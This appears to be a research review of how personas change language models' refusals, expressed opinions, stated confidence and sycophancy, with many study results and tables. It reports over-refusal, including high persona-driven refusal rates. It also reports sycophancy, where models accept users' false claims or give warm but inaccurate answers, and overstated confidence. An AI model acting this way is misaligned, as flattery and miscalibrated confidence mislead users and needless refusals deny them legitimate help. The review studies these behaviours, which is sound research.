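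A persona effect of 2.7 is still large. The odds of refusal were about 14 times as high for a Black person as for an atheist, the regression's baseline persona. The ranking also depends on which models the researchers included. Llama 2 refused so often that it makes the choice of model look very important, while in Qwen1.5-32B and Gemma2-9B the persona caused nearly every refusal on the offensiveness task. According to the paper's abstract, personas matter less as models become more capable. This is true of the Llama and Qwen models but not of Gemma, whose second generation refused more than its first.

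Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues see the differences between personas as a sign of bias, particularly toward vulnerable groups. Black personas produced the most refusals (14.7 percent across tasks), but White personas came second at 12.3 percent. Muslim and transgender personas were at about 8 percent, and male and able-bodied personas were close to 4 percent. The models may have refused because the question was about what people of a certain race find offensive, and some readers would call that a reasonable refusal.

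Some of the recorded refusals may be answers. A program counted any reply that began with certain words as a refusal, including "no" followed by a comma or a period. Most of the prompts asked "would a Black person classify it as" one label or another, so a reply could begin with "No," and go on to answer. Among the open-format prompts, changing this wording to "A Black person would label this text as" cut the odds of a recorded refusal to about a fifth of what they were. Adding "Only answer with the label" had roughly the same effect. The researchers didn't check the program's classifications by hand, so it isn't known how much of the drop from rewording reflects fewer real refusals.

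### Opinions on contested questions

Models differ widely in how often they give an opinion, even without a persona that encourages or discourages it. The next table shows refusal rates, in percent, from *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026).

| Model | Abortion | Catalan independence | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 76 | 35 | 0 |
| Mistral | 78 | 75 | 0 |
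| Grok | 85 | 70 | 0 |
| Claude | 92 | 96 | 0 |
| Gemma | 100 | 100 | – |

The zeros for climate change probably reflect the scientific evidence, which makes the subject closer to a factual question. On abortion, an opinionated persona could in principle have a huge effect on Gemma but could barely raise GPT's rate, so an experiment on one model would be weak evidence about the others.

Willingness also depends on what the user asks for. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) tested six models on helping users write texts about 107 issues from the Swedish election. There was no issue on which Claude refused most requests. Most of Grok's texts were exclusively in favor of the proposition on 50 issues. GPT's were mostly neutral or ambivalent on 77, so its low refusal rate on abortion doesn't mean that it usually takes sides. The issues were also different, so the task may explain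 only part of the contrast.

In *MillStone* (2025), Claude Opus 4 frequently refused when a prompt explicitly asked it to take a stance, while the other models rarely did. In the 2026 audit, by contrast, four models besides Claude refused at least three-quarters of the time on abortion. The two studies used different model versions and prompts, and either could explain the different results.

Small changes in wording can reverse the position a model takes. In *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026), every model changed its stance at least once when the researchers rephrased a question, and Mistral did so in 11 cases. Researchers who use a single wording in a persona experiment could easily mistake this variation for an effect of the persona.

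Hedderich, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What's the Difference?*, come closest to showing that a persona changes how firmly a model commits to a position. They took 500 opinion questions from an earlier study, which had limited models to answering "True" or "False", and let a model answer in full. The prompt's formatting had a large effect on the answers. With a line break between the parts of the prompt, about half the answers agreed with the opinion, but with a double vertical bar instead, 92 percent disagreed. When a space was added, 12 percent of answers included a counterpoint introduced by "However", compared with 3 percent with the line break.

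They also gave the model personas such as a conservative person who values tradition. With one combination of persona and prompt, 20 percent of the answers used phrases such as "partially true" instead of a plain true or false. The original format would have forced these into one of the two categories. Another persona sometimes led the model to tell readers what they believed instead of giving its own answer, which a count of "True" and "False" would also miss. These are individual findings from a method for spotting differences between texts, so they show that such effects occur but not how common they are.

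A brief search found no experiment that gave a model a blunt, decisive or opinionated persona, compared it with the no-persona baseline, and reported the share of replies that stated a judgment. Two studies include relevant prompts. *Beacon* uses a "decisive AI Evaluator" persona, but the model must choose between two responses every time, so it would commit even without the word "decisive". *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* includes personas of this kind, but they describe the user rather than the model.

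A blunt persona may push a model both toward and away from taking a position. The "objective" persona in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) includes an instruction to correct users directly, which could lead to more firm judgments, and a statement that "I don't know" is better than a confident wrong answer, which could lead to fewer. Even if both instructions worked, their effects could cancel out in a single average over factual and contested questions.

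### What developers allow

Companies now publish rules on when their models should give opinions, and these probably limit what a persona can do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) calls for "professional reticence" about personal opinions on hot-button issues such as abortion. Claude can explain the arguments, and Anthropic considers it honest to withhold an opinion. On other matters, the constitution warns against "wishy-washy" answers and unnecessary caveats. If the training worked as intended, a user who wants a verdict on a contract should therefore get one without a blunt persona.

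The same document lets operators, the businesses and developers who build on Claude, give it a persona and change its default behavior within Anthropic's policies. Reticence is one of these defaults, so an operator might be able to loosen it with an opinionated persona. Users get somewhat less latitude than operators.

When OpenAI revised its *Model Spec* in February 2025, it encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions "without promoting any particular agenda". According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, OpenAI also wrote that refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda. Thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* notes that the instruction to assume an objective point of view has only user-level authority, which means that a developer or user can override it. OpenAI updated the document again in August 2026, but its *Model Release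 Notes* (2026) list no change to the rules on opinions or personas.

These rules are consistent with the gap between GPT and Claude on abortion. *SpecEval* (2025), an audit of 16 models, offers some further support, finding that OpenAI's models tended to do better on rules about presenting varied political opinions and avoiding judgmental refusals. But published rules can't explain everything, since Grok and Gemma also refused most of the time, and training may not produce exactly the behavior a company describes.

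Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should be more careful with instructions that unlock non-default behavior than with instructions to act more conservatively. It should therefore be easier for a cautious persona to stop Claude from discussing topics it normally discusses than for an opinionated persona to get it to take sides on abortion. Placing each persona once in the system prompt and once in the user's message, with the same questions each time, would test this prediction.

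## Does a persona change how confident the model says it is?

A model can give the same definite answer with low or high confidence. If a user asks for a probability, it might reply "Wout Weghorst, 60 percent" or "Wout Weghorst, 95 percent". People use these numbers to decide which answers to check, so a persona that raised them without improving the answers would do harm that an accuracy score doesn't measure.

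### Measuring calibration

A model is well calibrated if about 80 percent of the answers it gives with 80 percent confidence are right, and likewise at other levels. The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving larger bins more weight:

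ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy − average confidence|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives 60 answers with 90 percent confidence and gets 45 of them right, or 75 percent. It gives the other 40 with 70 percent confidence and gets 28 right, or 70 percent. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.09.

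Expected calibration error (ECE) doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. For example, a model might predict its score on a ten-question quiz, once as an expert and once as a layman, and get six questions right both times.

| | Expert | Layman |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted score | 8 | 4 |
| Actual score | 6 | 6 |
| Confidence minus accuracy | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| ECE | 0.2 | 0.2 |

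The model is overconfident with the expert persona and underconfident with the layman persona, but its expected calibration error (ECE) is the same with both. Users who relied on its stated confidence would trust too many of the expert's answers and waste time checking correct answers from the layman.

A model can also have a low ECE without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (Xia, Ulmer and colleagues, 2026) simulated a method that gave every answer 50 percent confidence. Half the answers were right, so its ECE was zero. In *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 solved 93.6 percent of a set of grade-school math problems and gave 100 percent confidence every time, so its ECE was only 0.064. Many studies therefore also report AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher stated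 confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

If a persona lowered every confidence score by the same amount, an overconfident model's ECE would improve and its AUROC would stay the same. The scores would be closer to the model's actual accuracy on average, but no better at distinguishing wrong answers from right ones.

### Experts, laypeople and a person called A

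In *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology. The high school and college questions came from MMLU, and the hardest came from GPQA, a set of multiple-choice questions written by people who have or are working toward a PhD. Each prompt contained ten questions. One prompt asked the model only for its answers, and another asked it to estimate, without answering, how many it could get right.

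Even without a persona, GPT-4o reported much lower confidence when it estimated its accuracy separately from answering. On GPQA physics, it predicted a score of 70.6 percent when it answered and estimated in the same prompt, and 57.8 percent when it only estimated. Its actual score was about 41 percent in both cases. On 100 SimpleQA questions, its average confidence was 87 percent when it gave a confidence figure with each answer and 25 percent when it estimated separately. Its accuracy was 31 and 36 percent, respectively.

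The researchers then used three roles: an expert in the subject, a layman and a randomly chosen person. They compared the model's error about each role with its error about itself:

overplacement = (confidence − accuracy) for the role − (confidence − accuracy) for itself

If the model in the example above predicted seven right answers for itself and got six, the expert's overplacement would be 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and the layman's would be −0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3. In the real experiment, overplacement was positive for the expert and negative for the layman in all three models, while their accuracy stayed about the same in every role. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model reports higher confidence when it plays an expert and lower confidence when it plays a layman.

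The prompts don't quite support that conclusion. To get the answers, the researchers told the model "You are a" followed by the role. To get the confidence, they described someone called A, who was an expert or a layman in the subject, and asked how many questions A could answer correctly. A low estimate for a layman on PhD-level physics is sensible. It looks like an error only because the researchers compared it with the model's own score when told to play a layman. The model answered as well as ever in that role, much like the models playing kindergarteners in RoleCapBench. The experiment shows that models expect experts to know more than laypeople, but it is weak evidence about whether playing an expert makes a model more confident in its own answers.

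The same study's demographic personas are a better test, because both prompts addressed the model as the persona and asked how many questions "you" could answer. Llama and Claude underestimated their scores with every race, gender and age group, while GPT-4o's estimates stayed close to its scores. The underestimates were larger for female personas than for male ones, and larger for people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than for those in between. The paper doesn't support any ranking by race, because its introduction describes Asian personas as more confident than others but its conclusion lists them among the underconfident.

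Part of this underconfidence may come from the method. Without a persona, Claude answered 89.3 percent of the college biology questions correctly but had an ECE of 17.1 points when it estimated its confidence separately. Overconfidence alone can't produce an error that large, since confidence could exceed accuracy by at most 10.7 points. So the model's confidence must already have been too low on easy questions.

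### Confident, cautious and anxious models

Xiong and colleagues had tried temperament personas two years earlier. They put either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT" before a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, an answer and a confidence figure. They tested only the June 2023 version of ChatGPT.

| Persona | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 0.274 | 0.568 |
| Cautious | 0.281 | 0.595 |

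The two personas' confidence figures looked almost the same, and the cautious persona had a slightly higher expected calibration error (ECE). The confident persona's confidence could not have risen much. Its accuracy was 71 percent, so an ECE of 0.274 implies an average confidence of about 98 percent if the model was overconfident at every level. But the cautious persona's confidence barely changed, even though it could have fallen a lot.

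Models often state high confidence even without a persona. Xiong and colleagues found that the confidence stated by several models was mostly between 80 and 100 percent, usually in multiples of five. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters give close to the maximum more than 90 percent of the time when asked only for a percentage. A test of an expert or confident persona on such a model could easily find no effect because its stated confidence has almost no room to rise.

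Longer descriptions of a temperament had more effect on confidence. In *Judging with Personality and Confidence*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) had five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, grade how relevant a passage was to a search query. They wrote ten personas, a high and a low version of each of the "Big Five" personality traits. After each grade, they gave the model the same persona again and asked how confident it was, from 0 to 100. With the highly neurotic persona, models reported less confidence when they were wrong, but also when they were right. With the highly conscientious persona, they were confident when right but still too confident when wrong.

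The neurotic persona's result shows little more than the model following its prompt, which told it to make self-critical remarks and "voice insecurity". The result for low conscientiousness is more surprising. That persona is casual, messy and prone to procrastination. Its prompt doesn't mention confidence, yet the persona had the best overall balance between overconfidence and underconfidence.

However, the balance score can improve even if the model gets no better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. The score is the harmonic mean of the average confidence on right answers and one minus the average confidence on wrong answers. A model that gives the same confidence c to every answer scores 2c(1 − c), which is 0.095 at 95 percent confidence and 0.5 at 50 percent. A persona could therefore raise the score a great deal just by moving every confidence figure toward 50 percent.

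The baseline in this experiment sometimes included a persona too, because one of the two grading prompts began "You are an expert in evaluating the relevance of text passages". GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B were tested only with that prompt, so their results compare an expert persona with an expert persona that also has a temperament.

In one medical study, confidence and performance rose together. *Evaluating large language models for diagnostic reasoning from unstructured clinical narratives* gave GPT-4 and Mixtral increasingly specialized roles, from medical assistant to neurologist to "expert epileptologist", and compared these roles with that of an ordinary AI assistant in diagnosing epilepsy. GPT-4's performance improved by 13.68 percent and its confidence by 9 percent. Mixtral's performance improved by 4.47 percent and its confidence by 8 percent. The higher confidence was therefore at least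 partly justified, more clearly for GPT-4 than for Mixtral. But most of the larger exam studies found no such gain in accuracy, so when a specialist role does raise confidence, the answers will often be no better.

### The role, the question or the model

The kind of role could explain why experts and laymen had a large effect and "confident" and "cautious" had almost none. A model can estimate a score from an expert's or a layman's level of knowledge, but "cautious" describes only a manner. The personality experiment also used manners, but its prompts were several sentences long and they did change the numbers, so the amount of detail probably matters too. The "shy and bashful" prompt in *MetaFaith* is similarly explicit, with a request for "caution and humility in your confidence level". Detail mattered in the same way for the weak-student personas.

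The way researchers ask for confidence is a more likely explanation. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) investigated where in a reply the stated confidence comes from by altering the network's internal activity at one token at a time. Changes at the last token of the answer affected the stated confidence, but changes at the first token did not. The results suggest that the network collects information about its confidence at the line break just after the answer, then retrieves it when producing a number. A single adjective at the top of the prompt may have little effect on this assessment of the answer. When the model estimates a score without answering, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, it has no answer to assess and must rely on the questions and whatever the prompt says about the person.

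Adding a persona also rewords the prompt, so a change in confidence can be attributed to the persona only if it is larger than the change ordinary rewording causes. Xia and colleagues worded the instruction to answer in ten ways and found that, when the answer stayed the same, stated confidence had an average spread of only one to two percentage points on two sets of factual questions. A shift of just a few points would therefore be enough to distinguish the effect of a persona that appears only in that instruction. A persona that changes the confidence question, as the description of A did, would have to be compared with other rewordings of that question.

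The choice of model also matters, because demographic personas lowered the estimates of Llama and Claude but hardly affected GPT-4o. But it can't be the main reason the results on experts conflict, because all three models in that study rated the expert above the layman. The conflict most likely comes from the difference between asking about A and asking about the model's own answer. Researchers could test this by giving one model the expert, layman, confident and cautious roles and asking about its confidence in each role both before and after it answers, always in the second person.

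### Confidence and the decision to answer

Stated confidence would matter more if it also affected whether the model answers at all. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested this without personas in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions and measured confidence in two ways. One was the probability the model gave its chosen option, adjusted to match its accuracy on other questions. The other was a verbal rating, from "No chance" to "Almost certain", which the model gave in response to a separate prompt that included its answer.

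They then asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6 percent of them. The adjusted probability from the first round predicted these abstentions much better than the question's difficulty or topic did. A ten-percentage-point increase in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and the model was equally likely to answer or abstain at 77 percent confidence.

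The model was not very good at choosing which questions to skip. It answered 63.7 percent of all the questions correctly in the first round and 69.1 percent of those it attempted in the second. If its underlying answers stayed the same, it would have been right on about 60 percent of the questions it declined. The prompt encouraged it to decline by including a false warning that some questions might have no correct answer and the advice that it was "better to be safe than sorry". As in Ling and colleagues' logic problems, some of the abstention came from the prompt.

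To test for a causal effect, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. They averaged its activity on 25 questions it had answered correctly with high confidence, then subtracted the average for 25 it had answered correctly with low confidence. They added this difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, while the model answered 500 new questions. The table shows the strongest settings in each direction. The last two rows are derived from the first two.

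| | Low confidence | High confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Attempted | 33.5% | 93.0% |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 59.2% | 53.7% |
| Right, of all questions | 19.8% | 49.9% |
| Wrong, of all questions | 13.7% | 43.1% |

A real model showed the same pattern as the invented example of the blunt persona. Its share of right answers more than doubled, and its share of wrong answers tripled.

The causal claim needs a qualification because the researchers defined high confidence as a large gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. The pattern they added to the network may therefore include a tendency to avoid abstaining as well as confidence in the answer. Their estimate that shifts in confidence account for 67 percent of the effect has the same problem, because that measure also includes the probability of abstaining. The first-round predictions avoid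 this problem, because the model could not abstain when the researchers measured its confidence, but they are only correlations.

### Which signal a persona changes

Kumaran and colleagues found that the verbal rating and the adjusted probability were only loosely related, with correlations of about 0.3 to 0.4. Each helped predict abstention in all four models they analyzed, even though the verbal rating was worse at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. But a persona that changes the model's stated confidence might affect only the final wording, without changing the model's readiness to answer.

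The closest evidence suggests that a prompt can change how confident a model sounds without a matching change in its internal confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) used a system prompt telling models that they were good at judging their own uncertainty and had special access to it, which assigns a trait much as a persona does. Earlier work had found that such prompts make expressions like "probably" match a model's uncertainty better. In this study, however, the internal confidence measured for each expression did not follow the change in wording, and it distinguished the expressions less clearly than before. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* cites a 2026 study by Miao and Ungar, who found that networks represent stated confidence and calibration along perpendicular directions, so a prompt could in principle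 shift one without the other.

A persona could also affect the decision to answer without changing confidence at all. Kumaran and colleagues describe abstention as a comparison between confidence C and a threshold T:

chance of abstaining = σ((T − C)/τ)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that runs from 0 to 1, and τ sets how gradual the switch is. When C equals T, the chance is one half. In another experiment, the researchers told the models to answer only if their confidence was above a given percentage. Raising that percentage increased abstention, and the confidence measured in the first round remained a strong predictor of abstention. This suggests that instructions can move the threshold separately from confidence, though not reliably. The first version of the instruction had almost no effect on Gemma, which responded properly only after the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and chose the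 one that worked best.

The persona "You are a blunt analyst" might work in the same way. If it lowered GPT-4o's threshold for answering from 77 to 50 percent, the model would usually answer a question when it was 60 percent confident, and it could still say 60 percent when asked how sure it was. An experiment that recorded only stated confidence would show no effect, even though the persona had made the model much more willing to answer.

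## Do blunt or agreeable personas change whether a model corrects the user?

People often include their own answer when they ask a question, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." The model can correct the mistake or go along with it. Researchers call agreeing with a user at the expense of accuracy "sycophancy", and usually measure it as the share of false claims a model accepts. A blunt persona might lower this share, and an agreeable one might raise it.

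In some tests, the user includes a false claim with the question. In others, the user rejects an answer the model has already given. Some tests use opinions with no correct answer, so they measure agreement but not correction.

### Seven conditions and 20 false claims

The closest test of a "be blunt" prompt is in *The Alignment Floor* by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026). They presented Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Amazon Nova Lite with 20 false claims from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, as a user's confident assertions. They tested each model with no persona, with a persona high in each of the "Big Five" personality traits, and with a skeptic persona. The table shows the percentage of false claims that each model went along with.

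| Persona | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Amazon Nova Lite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 30 |
| Open | 15 | 45 |
| Conscientious | 15 | 40 |
| Extraverted | 15 | 50 |
| Agreeable | 15 | 35 |
| Neurotic | 20 | 45 |
| Skeptic | 15 | 5 |

Two of these personas are blunt, but in different ways. The extravert is "bold, assertive, and decisive" and states opinions confidently. The skeptic is "skeptical, direct, and challenging", prefers correctness to politeness, and doesn't accept claims at face value. On Nova, the extravert accepted the most false claims and the skeptic the fewest.

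Zhang and colleagues suggest that the skeptic prompt works because it tells the model to resist claims, while the others encourage it to engage with them. The prompts' wording fits this explanation. The extravert prompt describes a way of speaking but not what to do when the user is wrong, so a model could follow it by agreeing confidently. The conscientious prompt describes a persona that values accuracy and double-checks everything, but it doesn't mention other people's claims either, and the model using it still accepted 40 percent of the claims. "You are a blunt analyst" also doesn't say what to do when the user is wrong, so these results don't predict whether it would make Nova more or less likely to correct the user.

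### How much 20 claims can show

Each condition had 20 claims, so one claim changes the rate by five percentage points. Nova accepted 6 false claims without a persona, 10 as an extravert and 1 as a skeptic. Zhang and colleagues compared each persona's count with the no-persona count using Fisher's exact test, which gives the probability of a gap at least this large if the persona made no difference. That probability was 0.17 for the extravert and 0.046 for the skeptic.

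Those figures match one-sided tests, which count only gaps in the direction observed. The more common two-sided tests give p-values of about 0.33 and 0.09. The researchers also compared six personas with the same baseline, which makes it more likely that one would stand out by chance. The skeptic result is suggestive, but the extravert result on its own is very weak evidence.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the individual comparisons are weak, so they rely on the overall pattern. All five personality traits raised Nova's rate, and Zhang and colleagues calculate the probability of this happening by chance as 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent. But that calculation treats the five results as independent, when all five are compared with the same baseline. If Nova happened to do unusually well without a persona, every trait would look harmful. Even if none of the traits had any effect, the baseline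 could have the lowest of the six rates up to one time in six, or about 17 percent.

They also report that personas had "zero effect" on Claude. A rate of 3 in 20 has a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 3 to 38 percent, so the true rate under any one persona is uncertain. The similarity between conditions is better evidence for this claim. If the true rate were 15 percent and each condition used a fresh sample of claims, the highest and lowest of the seven results would typically differ by about 20 points. The actual results differed by only 5, probably because every condition used the same 20 claims and Claude went along with much the same ones each time.

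The personas therefore seem to have changed little on these claims. But if a persona changed Claude's response to one in ten such claims, a sample of 20 would still include none of the affected claims 12 percent of the time (0.9²⁰), so "no effect detected" would be more accurate than "zero effect".

Zhang and colleagues attribute the contrast between the models to Claude's stronger alignment training. That is plausible, but with only two models they can't separate the effect of alignment training from that of other differences. Nova may have had less information about some of the subjects, and a model is less likely to reject a claim it can't identify as false.

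### Agreeable characters

Agreeableness affected Nova the least of the five traits, adding only one false claim. Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) reached a different conclusion from a much larger experiment in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*. They wrote short descriptions of 275 characters, such as a private equity partner who strips the assets of failing factories and a therapist who helps victims of domestic abuse. Thirteen open-weight models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, first used a 40-item personality questionnaire to rate how agreeable each character was. The models then played the characters and responded to 4,950 opinions that invited agreement, typically by ending in "Don't you agree?"

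A response scored 1 for agreeing, 0.5 for partly agreeing and 0 for disagreeing. In nine of the 13 models, more agreeable characters had significantly higher average scores, with correlations from 0.22 to 0.87. The largest effect size is d = 2.33 in the paper's abstract but 1.28 in its tables.

A correlation can be high even when the difference in scores is small. The next table gives average scores, multiplied by 100, for five of the models. For each model, Shah and colleagues split the characters at the median agreeableness score.

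| Model | Correlation | No persona | Less agreeable half | More agreeable half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 36 | 1.0 | 9.1 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.85 | 12 | 3.2 | 9.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.57 | 46 | 24.6 | 32.8 |
| Gemma 3 1B | −0.20 | 37 | 61.6 | 56.7 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −0.48 | 39 | 41.0 | 39.5 |

Agreeableness correlated with agreement most strongly in Llama, but Llama's more agreeable characters scored only eight points above the rest, and well below Llama with no persona. In all nine models where agreeableness predicted agreement, even the more agreeable half of the characters agreed less than the model did with no persona. Almost any character reduced agreement in these models, though agreeable ones had a smaller effect.

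Agreement in this experiment isn't always sycophancy. For example, one user argues that schools should abolish grades, and a character could sincerely share that view. The researchers didn't also have users argue the opposite side, so they can't tell whether agreeable characters defer to the user or just share more of the opinions in the prompts.

The two studies probably conflict less than they seem to, because they make different comparisons. Shah and colleagues compared agreeable characters with disagreeable ones, while Zhang and colleagues compared an agreeable persona with the default assistant, which is already agreeable. On a short questionnaire, Nova scored 4 out of 5 for agreeableness without a persona and 5 with the agreeable one, so the persona had little room to make a difference. Zhang and colleagues' least agreeable persona, the skeptic, scored 1. Nova accepted 7 of the 20 false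 claims as the agreeable persona and 1 as the skeptic, a difference in the direction Shah and colleagues would predict.

The type of question may also matter, because an agreeable character can accept an opinion without saying anything false but must give up a correct answer to accept a misconception. In any case, a difference of one claim in 20 is too small to show that agreeableness matters less than extraversion.

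### What users thought of an "objective" assistant

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* compares an "objective" persona with no persona and with two sycophantic ones. The objective persona is close to what many people probably want from a blunt analyst. Its prompt instructs GPT-5.4-mini to correct mistakes directly, skip unnecessary praise, change its position only for a genuine reason, and keep a tone that is "direct and respectful, not combative". The soft sycophantic persona starts by agreeing and raises concerns gently, while the hard one never tells users they are wrong.

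| Measure (%) | Objective | No persona | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on MMLU-Pro | 53.0 | 54.3 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| Accuracy on TruthfulQA after repeated challenges | 81.9 | 59.6 | 44.7 | 8.7 |
| Feedback more positive after "I really like" the work | 65.2 | 94.7 | 91.6 | 90.4 |

The four scores were almost the same on MMLU-Pro, where the user makes no claim, but differed by more than 70 points on TruthfulQA, where a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. The personas had little effect on what the model could answer, but a large effect on whether it kept its answer when someone objected. Each prompt describes almost exactly the behavior that the TruthfulQA test measures, so the result shows that the model followed instructions about disagreement, not that a label such as "objective analyst" would have the same effect.

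The differences between personas were smaller under milder pressure. When the user suggested a wrong answer along with the question, the share of answers that became wrong ranged from 3.0 percent with the objective persona to 9.7 percent with the hard-sycophantic one. When the user only questioned the first answer, it ranged from 4.2 to 15.4 percent.

The researchers then had 200 people discuss three contested topics, including the four-day workweek, with one of the four personas. On five-point scales, participants rated the objective persona 0.78 points lower than the default assistant for respect, 0.64 lower for satisfaction and 0.52 lower for trust. The two sycophantic personas did not score significantly higher than the default assistant, possibly because the default already agreed with users so often.

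Participants also became less confident in their opinion after 13.9 percent of discussions with the objective persona, compared with 3.6 percent with the default assistant. In a second experiment, 198 people revised two emails using feedback from one of the personas. Their final drafts were about equally good whichever persona they had.

The discussion topics had no correct answer, so these ratings don't show that people prefer wrong answers, and participants never saw the objective persona's main advantage. They may also have disliked its tone more than its disagreement, since its prompt also asks for brevity and little praise. Still, a developer who chose between these personas by user ratings would reject the one that is best at keeping to correct answers.

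### Prompting and training

A developer can also train a model to have a particular temperament. For *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite replies from real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, from Llama-8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and tested them on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

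Even when the user stated no belief, the warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness. The abstract reports increases of 10 to 30 points, which must refer to particular models or conditions, because the average increase on each of the four tests was between 4.9 and 8.6 points.

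The Oxford Internet Institute's summary of the research (2026) gives the example of whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Most models reply that this is a hoax, but a warm model called coughing "an interesting response" and described the relief it can sometimes provide.

Scores on MMLU and grade-school math hardly changed, except that Llama-8B lost 8.6 points on MMLU, so the training did not damage the models' knowledge in general. In line with the role-play account, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that warm language and reluctance to contradict people go together in the human writing models learn from, so training for one also brings the other.

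They also trained three of the models on replies in a "cold" style, which was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. This is the closest any of these studies came to training a blunt model. Error rates changed by between a 3-point increase and a 13-point decrease, with most of the improvement in Llama-70B. The cold models consistently made fewer errors than the warm ones. Cold and warm replies may differ in more than warmth, but the result makes it unlikely that retraining alone caused the warm models' errors.

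When the researchers used a system prompt to ask Llama-70B, Qwen-32B and GPT-4o for warmth, accuracy fell less than it did after training, and less consistently across models and tests. The largest drops were 14 points for Qwen and 12 for Llama, both when the user stated a false belief. The prompt appears in an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025). It tells the model to act like the user's closest and most supportive friend, but to change only its communication style. Unlike the hard-sycophantic prompt, it never tells the model to accept false claims, so asking only for a warmer style can still affect accuracy. The researchers did not test a cold system prompt, which would have been closer to "be blunt".

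### Does a skeptic also reject true claims?

None of these experiments includes users who say something true, so a model that contradicted everyone would get a perfect score. Nova's skeptic persona reduced agreement with false claims from 30 to 5 percent. If it also reduced agreement with true claims from, say, 95 to 70 percent, the gap between the two would still be 65 points, and the model would disagree more often without being any better at telling true claims from false ones.

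In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether a persona changes how often a model corrects the user, though they didn't use a persona prompt. Instead, they pushed Qwen 3 32B toward a role by adding a pattern to its internal activity as it responded. Lu and colleagues had recorded these patterns while models played various roles. Given eight true and eight false claims, the model stated the correct fact all 16 times as a skeptic and all 16 times as a judge. With the devil's advocate pattern, three of the responses were too unclear to grade.

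The test was small and fairly easy. Qwen also judged all 16 claims correctly without any added pattern, and one of the false claims was that water is a chemical element. A skeptic that wrongly rejected one true claim in five would still have a 17 percent chance of judging eight true claims correctly in a row.

Better evidence of overcorrection comes from prompts that warn a model about sycophancy without giving it a persona. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) had either the user or a reliable source, such as an expert or a textbook, suggest an answer that differed from the model's own. In half the cases, the model was wrong and the suggestion was right. The warnings mentioned only the user, but they also made models less willing to accept answers from the reliable sources. Across four leading models, the drop in accepting users' answers was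 closely correlated with the drop in accepting reliable sources' answers (0.87).

The models showed a similar pattern when they were given no warning. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21 percent of the time and the reliable source's 27 percent of the time, compared with 78 and 98 percent for Claude Sonnet 5. Opus would look far better than Sonnet on a test that used only false claims from users, but it was also much less likely to accept a good correction.

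One of the warnings is an instruction to avoid being overly agreeable and to consider whether a claim is correct before accepting it. On Llama-3.1-8B, this warning cut the share of answers that changed under user pressure from 57.4 to 21.8 percent. But when the user gave an argument for the wrong answer, the rate at which the model gave in fell only from 89.7 to 79.2 percent.

The same warning lowered Llama's accuracy on trivia questions from 62.4 to 37.2 percent, although those questions contained no user claim. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 57.0 to 35.9 percent, but on MMLU-Pro it rose from 46.4 to 47.5 percent. The steady MMLU-Pro scores in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* therefore don't rule out losses on other kinds of question. Shapira and colleagues don't explain the drop in trivia scores. The warning may have made Llama reject correct answers, or answer in a way that the scoring did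 not accept.

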